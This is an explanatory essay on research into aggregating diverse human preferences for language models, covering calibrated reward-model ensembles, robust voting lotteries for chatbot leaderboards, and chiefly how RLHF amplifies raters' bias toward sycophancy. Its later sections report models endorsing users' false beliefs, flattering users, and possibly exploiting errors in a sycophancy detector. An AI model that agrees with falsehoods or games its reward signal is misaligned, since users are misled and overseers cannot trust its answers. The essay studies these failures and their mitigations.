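The method doesn't use annotators' identities. Halpern and colleagues count this as an advantage, because people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and narrow groups provide too little data. The drawback is that the real groups cannot be identified from vote shares. Suppose half of a population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. The vote on every pair splits evenly, as it would if half ranked them B, A, C and half C, A, B. Yet B is nobody's first choice in the first population and the first choice of half the people in the second.

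Halpern and colleagues accept this and look for any ensemble that reproduces the shares. Each member of the ensemble is therefore a consistent set of preferences that helps reproduce those shares, and it may not match the views of any actual community. A developer who labelled one member "the conservative model" would be claiming more than the data support. Asking annotators to rank several responses at once would provide some of the missing information.

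A calibrated ensemble could also include a member whose views most people would reject. To address this, the paper gives each reward model a disagreement score, the probability that it disagrees with a random annotator about a random pair. If $\Phi_{\min}$ is the lowest score that any reward model could have, a model is an outlier when its own score exceeds

$$\beta\,\Phi_{\min} + (\beta+1)\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

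for a chosen $\beta \ge 2$. Outliers have at most $1/(\beta-1)$ of the total weight, and removing them leaves an error of at most $(\sqrt{\varepsilon} + 1/(\beta-1))^2$.

This guarantee is weak with realistic numbers. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\beta = 5$, the error after removal could be as high as 0.1225, which is worse than the 0.09 of a single model on a 70/30 split. If the best possible reward model disagrees with annotators 8% of the time, the threshold reaches 100% and no model can count as an outlier. Also, the score measures how unusual a view is, which is a poor guide to whether it is harmful.

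Someone then has to decide how to use the ensemble. Halpern and colleagues describe three options. The system can show users several answers or merge them into one, it can choose the member that best fits a user's stated preference, or it can pick a member at random in proportion to the weights. In the 70/30 case, a system that always gives the majority's response satisfies 70% of users. Random selection satisfies only $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$, but people in the minority get the response they prefer 30% of the time instead of never. Deciding which is fairer is an ethical question that can't be settled by calibration.

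Matching ensemble members to users could satisfy nearly everyone, but it could also create echo chambers, where people hear only what they already believe. Halpern and colleagues give this as one reason to keep the ensemble small, so that nobody gets a model tailored to them alone. A small ensemble does limit tailoring, but it may do little to prevent political echo chambers, because two models are enough to separate left from right. The experiments don't test whether it prevents them.

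An alternative that takes fewer resources is to instruct one model to answer from a particular perspective. Halpern and colleagues object that models often give inconsistent or stereotyped answers to such instructions. The evidence they cite is from early 2025, and newer models may do better.

### Protecting the worst-served group

Averaging also affects which chatbots are considered the best. On the website LMArena, users compare responses from two randomly chosen models and vote for the better one, and a Bradley–Terry fit turns the votes into a leaderboard. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the ranking with a set of models and a probability for each.

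They start from an older idea in voting theory. Let $M_{ij}$ be the share of voters who prefer model $i$ to model $j$ minus the share who prefer $j$ to $i$. A maximal lottery is a probability distribution $p$ over models that solves

$$\max_p \min_q \; p^\top M q,$$

where $p^\top M q$ is the average margin when one model is drawn from $p$ and its opponent from $q$. No model or mixture of models beats a maximal lottery on average. If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets all the probability. If the majorities form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, the lottery spreads the probability over the cycle.

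A small change in the mix of voters can change a maximal lottery abruptly. Khalaf and colleagues illustrate this with three models and two groups of users, where every contest within each group ends 80% to 20%. English speakers prefer Model 1 to both of the others and Model 2 to Model 3. Spanish speakers agree except that they prefer Model 3 to Model 1, which creates a cycle. If English speakers cast 51% of the votes, the maximal lottery is Model 1 alone. If they cast 49%, it is almost exactly half Model 1 and half Model 3.

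A robust lottery maximises the worst result over a whole set $\mathcal{M}$ of plausible margin tables:

$$\max_p \min_{M \in \mathcal{M}} \min_q \; p^\top M q.$$

If $\mathcal{M}$ contains every possible mix of the two groups, the solution in this example is two thirds Model 1 and one third Model 2.

| Choice of models | Lowest win rate in either language |
|---|---|
| Model 1 alone | 20%, against Model 3 in Spanish |
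| One third each | 30%, against Model 1 in English |
| Two thirds Model 1, one third Model 2 | 40%, against Model 1 in both languages and Model 3 in Spanish |

The robust lottery includes Model 2, even though most people in both languages prefer Model 1, because Model 2 beats Model 3, the only model that beats Model 1. Such a lottery therefore protects against losing badly to a rival, which isn't quite the same as giving each group its favorite model.

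For the main test, Khalaf and colleagues took LMArena votes on 23 models from April to July 2025 and grouped the votes by the language of the prompt. The maximal lottery was a single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The robust lottery was a mix of four: Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. On votes held back from the calculation, robust lotteries had a higher win rate in the worst-served group and a slightly lower one in the best-served groups. Newer models have since superseded all four, so the result is useful as a test of the method, not as advice on which models to use.

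The differences between languages are also less certain than the size of the dataset suggests. There were 26,172 votes on English prompts and only 2,565 on Chinese ones, all spread over many pairs of models. One of the sharpest disagreements, over Gemini 2.0 Flash and Opus 4, rests on 54 English comparisons, 17 Polish, 10 Russian and 5 Chinese. Some of the apparent reversals could easily be due to chance.

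Unlike pairwise calibration, this method requires someone to define the groups. Khalaf and colleagues used prompt language because the LMArena data had no other label for users. A robust lottery over languages does not protect older users or people with specialist questions, for example, and grouping users differently could produce a different lottery. The analyst also has to choose how far the mix of voters might shift. At the most cautious setting, the group with the worst result determines the outcome regardless of its size, so the 7% of votes on Chinese prompts could count for more than the 71% on English ones.

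### The case for one standard

The objection to representing disagreement is strongest where some annotators are wrong or the minority's choice is dangerous. If 10% of annotators prefer an answer with an arithmetic mistake, or one with usable instructions for a weapon, a perfectly calibrated ensemble gives that answer 10% of its weight. In such cases, using the majority's answer, or an expert's, is plainly better than reproducing the split.

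Halpern and colleagues partly grant this. They write that the assumption of a shared human intuition "may hold for alignment objectives such as ensuring model safety", and they direct their criticism at tasks where ideas of good behaviour differ between cultures and beliefs. They also think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than copying public opinion on highly contested or sensitive issues, although they warn that frequent refusals make a system less useful and that neutral wording can conceal a bias.

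Both concessions make the proposal more modest than its criticism of single rewards might suggest. It applies best where people want different things and giving them different answers does little harm, such as in tone, everyday advice and creative writing. Such cases still make up a large part of chatbot use.

The two approaches can also be combined, with every member of the ensemble held to the same safety standard but free to differ elsewhere. Halpern and colleagues expect something like this in creative work, with safety constraints coexisting with a range of outputs. But their training procedure doesn't provide for it, because it trains the ensemble to match the vote share on every comparison, including the dangerous ones. A developer would have to remove those comparisons first or train all the members on the same safety data, and would need a single standard for deciding which comparisons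 are dangerous.

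## The view that optimisation magnifies raters' bias towards agreement

A calibrated ensemble represents disagreement among raters faithfully, so if most of them tend to favour responses that agree with the user, it will reproduce that bias. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira and colleagues argue that the optimisation stage of RLHF can then make the bias stronger. In their account, biased comparisons produce a reward that scores agreement too highly, and training against that reward makes the model endorse false beliefs more often.

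They measure sycophancy as the average probability that a model agrees with the user on prompts that convey a false belief. The user may state the belief or only imply it, for example by asking "why do all these so-called experts lie about climate change?"

### How optimisation shifts the answers

For a prompt $x$, RLHF looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}).$$

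The first term is the average reward. The second is the penalty for moving away from the base policy, in the form of a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Here $\beta$ is the strength of optimisation, and a larger $\beta$ makes departures from the base policy cheaper. The best policy has an exact formula:

$$\pi^\star(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{base}}}\big[e^{\beta r(x,y)}\big].$$

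Optimisation multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{\beta r}$, a weight that grows with the response's reward, $r$. It then divides by $Z$ so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Let $A$ be 1 for a response that agrees with the user's false belief and 0 for one that corrects it. The agreement rate after training is the base policy's average of $A e^{\beta r}$, divided by $Z$. Subtracting the original rate gives the covariance theorem:

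$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^\star}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[A] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\big(A,\, e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z}.$$

Agreement rises exactly when agreeing responses have a larger average weight than correcting ones, because that is when the covariance is positive. The same formula works for any bounded measure of behaviour, such as flattery.

Suppose the base policy agrees with a false belief half the time, correcting responses score 0, agreeing responses score 0.5, and $\beta$ is 1. Correcting responses then have a weight of 1 and agreeing responses a weight of $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65, so agreement rises to $1.65/(1+1.65)$, about 62%. If the base policy agrees only 2% of the time, the same reward raises the rate to only about 3.3%, because a model that already assigns high probability to the right answer produces few agreeing responses to reweight. With $\beta = 4$,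 the two rates would be about 88% and 13%.

The Bradley–Terry formula gives a score gap of 0.5 when 62% of raters prefer the agreeing response. So at $\beta = 1$, the model that started at 50% ends up agreeing about as often as raters prefer agreement. At $\beta = 4$ it agrees much more often than that, and in this sense optimisation magnifies the bias.

When $\beta$ is small, whether agreement rises or falls depends only on which group has the higher average reward. When optimisation is strong, rare, very high scores matter more. Suppose every agreeing response scores 1, while nine in ten correcting responses score 0 and the tenth scores 5. Agreeing responses have the higher average (1 against 0.5), so at $\beta = 0.1$ agreement rises slightly, from 50% to 51%. At $\beta = 1$ it falls to about 15%, because the few high-scoring corrections now make up most of the responses. Rare, high-scoring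 agreeing responses can have the opposite effect.

Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by generating $N$ responses and keeping the one with the highest score. Under this method, called best-of-$N$, agreement changes by $N\,\mathrm{Cov}(A, U^{N-1})$, where $U$ is the share of the base policy's responses that score no higher than a given response. Raising $N$ has much the same effect as raising $\beta$.

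### How raters' choices bias the reward

To trace the reward back to the raters, Shapira and colleagues look at comparisons between an agreeing response $y_1$ and a correcting response $y_0$. If $P(y_1 \succ y_0)$ is the share of raters who prefer the agreeing one, their bias statistic for the Bradley–Terry model is

$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1, y_0}\left[\log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right],$$

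where the average is over agreeing and correcting responses from the base policy. The logarithm converts each vote share into the score gap that would explain it. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices exactly, $B(x)$ equals the gap between the average rewards of the two groups.

A majority preference for agreement isn't enough to make $B(x)$ positive. Suppose 60% of raters prefer nine tenths of the agreeing responses to any correction, but only 1% prefer the remaining tenth, perhaps because those are absurd. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons on average. The first group's win rate implies a reward gap of about 0.41 and the second group's a gap of about −4.6, so $B(x)$ is about −0.09 and the average reward slightly favours correction. Shapira and colleagues prove that this reversal can happen even when agreement wins almost every comparison.

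This reversal guarantees a fall in agreement only under weak optimisation. In this example, agreement rises from 50% to about 57% at $\beta = 1$, because the absurd responses have almost no weight by then and the other agreeing responses still have an advantage.

If the Bradley–Terry model fits badly, $B(x)$ can have the wrong sign. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four responses where $B(x)$ is 0.316 but the average reward favours correction by 0.066. They also prove that any $B(x)$ above about 0.22 guarantees a reward gap in favour of agreement if every actual and predicted vote share for these pairs is between 10% and 90% and the predictions are off by two percentage points on average. This result assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can score each response freely, unlike the restricted models in linear social choice.

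Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder or more supportive, even if they don't share the user's belief. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found evidence of such a preference in Anthropic's data on helpfulness. They described pairs of responses by 23 features and used a regression to find which features predicted the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the most predictive, although truthful responses were also more likely to be chosen.

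Raters may also share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that RLHF produces more sycophancy when people rate answers to their own prompts than when independent raters do. They don't test this. A direct test would give the same prompts and responses to both groups and compare the resulting rewards.

### The smallest sufficient penalty

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of every response that agrees with a false belief. This multiplies the weight of those responses by $e^{-\beta\lambda}$. Let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the average weights of agreeing and correcting responses before the penalty. Agreement stays at its original rate if $e^{-\beta\lambda} m_1 = m_0$, so the smallest sufficient penalty is

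$$\lambda^\star = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}.$$

In the worked case, $m_1/m_0$ is $e^{0.5}$ and $\beta$ is 1, so the penalty is 0.5. It cancels the advantage of agreeing responses and brings the agreement rate back from 62% to 50%. Among all policies that agree no more often than the base policy, the result is the one closest to ordinary RLHF in KL divergence. The penalty is the same for every agreeing response, so it doesn't change the relative probabilities among agreeing responses or among the rest. The model therefore keeps whatever it learned from RLHF about writing a clear correction.

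The guarantee only prevents an increase, so a base model that endorses a false belief half the time will still do so half the time. A separate penalty for each prompt would also be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues derive a version with one $\lambda$ for all prompts that convey a false belief. This version holds the average rate down but allows agreement to rise on some prompts if it falls on others.

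Applying the penalty requires knowing which prompts contain false beliefs and which responses endorse them. When developers know the truth, they could often reward correct answers directly. Endorsement is also hard to detect, because a response can support a belief through selective framing without saying the user is right. Shapira and colleagues warn that a model trained against an imperfect detector may exploit the detector's errors. They didn't train a model with the penalty, so its effect on sycophancy and general quality is untested.

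The closest experiment is an earlier one by Papadatos and Freedman (2024), reported in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to a reward model's internal activations, to detect sycophancy, and subtracted its score from the reward. They used best-of-$N$, with $N$ up to 32, to choose feedback on 300 poems, and compared the feedback for users who said they liked a poem with the feedback for users who said they disliked it. With the ordinary reward, the feedback followed the user's opinion more closely as $N$ increased. The corrected reward reduced this effect.

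Shapira and colleagues cite Papadatos and Freedman's results as empirical support for a single global penalty. Papadatos and Freedman showed that subtracting a sycophancy signal can work, but they studied praise for poems, not false beliefs, and set the penalty's strength by a rule of thumb. Their results provide little evidence about whether a smaller penalty would preserve more of RLHF's benefits.

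Penalising one behaviour can also make others worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found that a penalty on length made a small Llama model's responses shorter but also more overconfident, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia fell. Agreement may be similarly hard to isolate. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the direction in reward models' activations that corresponds to agreement with the user. They couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems.

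### Experiments on the reward and the model

Shapira and colleagues tested their account on questions from SycophancyEval, a test set that Sharma and colleagues built from sources including TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and the mathematics dataset AQuA. In some prompts the user suggests an answer but says they are unsure, and in others the user challenges the model's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, Shapira's team generated 64 agreeing responses by instructing a model to support the user, and 64 correcting responses by instructing it to put accuracy first.

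They scored the responses with three public reward models trained on human comparisons: DeBERTa-v3, OpenLLaMA-3B and Beaver-7B. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, agreeing responses scored higher on average. The proportion was similar for all three models, although the largest has more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest.

The researchers then used best-of-$N$ on responses from a different language model, without instructing it to agree or correct. A larger $N$ made the chosen response sycophantic more often on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less often on the other prompts. The theory predicts both results, and the test also shows that a bias measured on artificial responses carries over to ordinary ones.

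However, the reward favoured correction on most prompts, so optimisation doesn't increase sycophancy everywhere. The overall effect depends on the size of the changes in each direction. Shapira and colleagues also compared a Llama 3 model before and after RLHF and found more sycophancy afterwards, but this comparison covers only one pair of models.

The 30 to 40% figure is uncertain too. Instructing a model to be supportive may change its tone as well as its answer, and the researchers didn't control for length or for how positive the wording was, so the reward models may have been responding partly to an encouraging style. Some prompts also fit the definition of a false belief poorly, such as one in which the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

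Fein and colleagues ran a cleaner test on five reward models, four of them newer and close to the state of the art. They kept only questions where the reward model scored the correct answer highest when the user made no suggestion. When the user then suggested a wrong answer, the reward models favoured it between 24% and 63% of the time. The older DeBERTa model had the highest rate, but one of the newer models reached 58%. Better reward models have reduced the problem but not removed it.

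### How strong the human bias is

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed measurements of raters' bias. The researchers used a language model to grade responses in three preference datasets, and distinguished appropriate agreement from agreement with claims that needed correction. The table covers only comparisons in which exactly one response agreed inappropriately, and gives the share in which raters preferred that response, calculated from the paper's figures.

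| Dataset | Who chose | Preferred the inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers in the role of the user | 58% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 55% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 50% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple story that annotators generally prefer flattery. That is fair, but the amplification theory needs only a small bias. Taken at face value, 55% corresponds to a score gap of about 0.21. That gap would raise agreement from 50% to about 55% at $\beta = 1$ and 74% at $\beta = 5$. The calculation is rough because it pools very different prompts and attributes the whole preference to agreement, though the preferred responses may also have been better in other ways. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train models on the data, so they didn't measure amplification.

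The bias is larger in datasets where the raters are users or play that role, which fits the conjecture about people rating their own prompts. But the datasets also differ in topics, instructions and responses, so this is weak support.

Sycophancy also has sources outside preference data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a short profile of the user immediately before a question, and inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The models were unchanged, so the profile alone caused the increase, although earlier training may explain why some models were much more sensitive to it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes research that traced sycophancy to late layers of the network, where agreement with the user overrides facts the model has learned. This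 is compatible with the account of Shapira and colleagues, because RLHF could have trained those layers to behave that way.

Much everyday sycophancy doesn't involve a false belief. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on requests for personal advice and on disputes between people. When given each side of the same dispute separately, the models told both sides that they were not in the wrong in 48% of cases. Cheng and colleagues also found that preference datasets reward this broader kind of sycophancy. The covariance theorem could cover it, but the penalty would need a different rule for deciding when agreement is a fault.

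### Feedback from rules or models

Shapira and colleagues suggest that their analysis supports replacing some human feedback with explicit rules or oversight by other models, which could avoid inheriting raters' biases. The case for this is strongest when a computer can check the answer, as with a mathematical proof or a program that must pass tests, because a correct checker does not reward agreement with a user's mistake.

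Advice and political questions usually have no such checker, and an AI judge may have the same bias as human raters. The covariance theorem applies to any reward, whatever its source. The experiments can't show whether AI feedback is better, because Shapira and colleagues deliberately left out reward models trained on AI feedback.

To test one way AI feedback can go wrong, Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write scoring instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained one small Llama model against an AI judge that followed these instructions, and another against a judge whose instructions favoured the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was higher with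 the original instructions for all 20 values, by an average of 3 percentage points.

They had chosen those 20 values for seeming likely to encourage sycophancy, and 20 values picked at random had effects in both directions. AI feedback therefore doesn't always favour agreement, but written rules can introduce the bias even when no human rater compares the responses. Developers can check for this bias before training by scoring responses that agree with the user and responses that correct the user on the same prompts, as Shapira and colleagues did with reward models.
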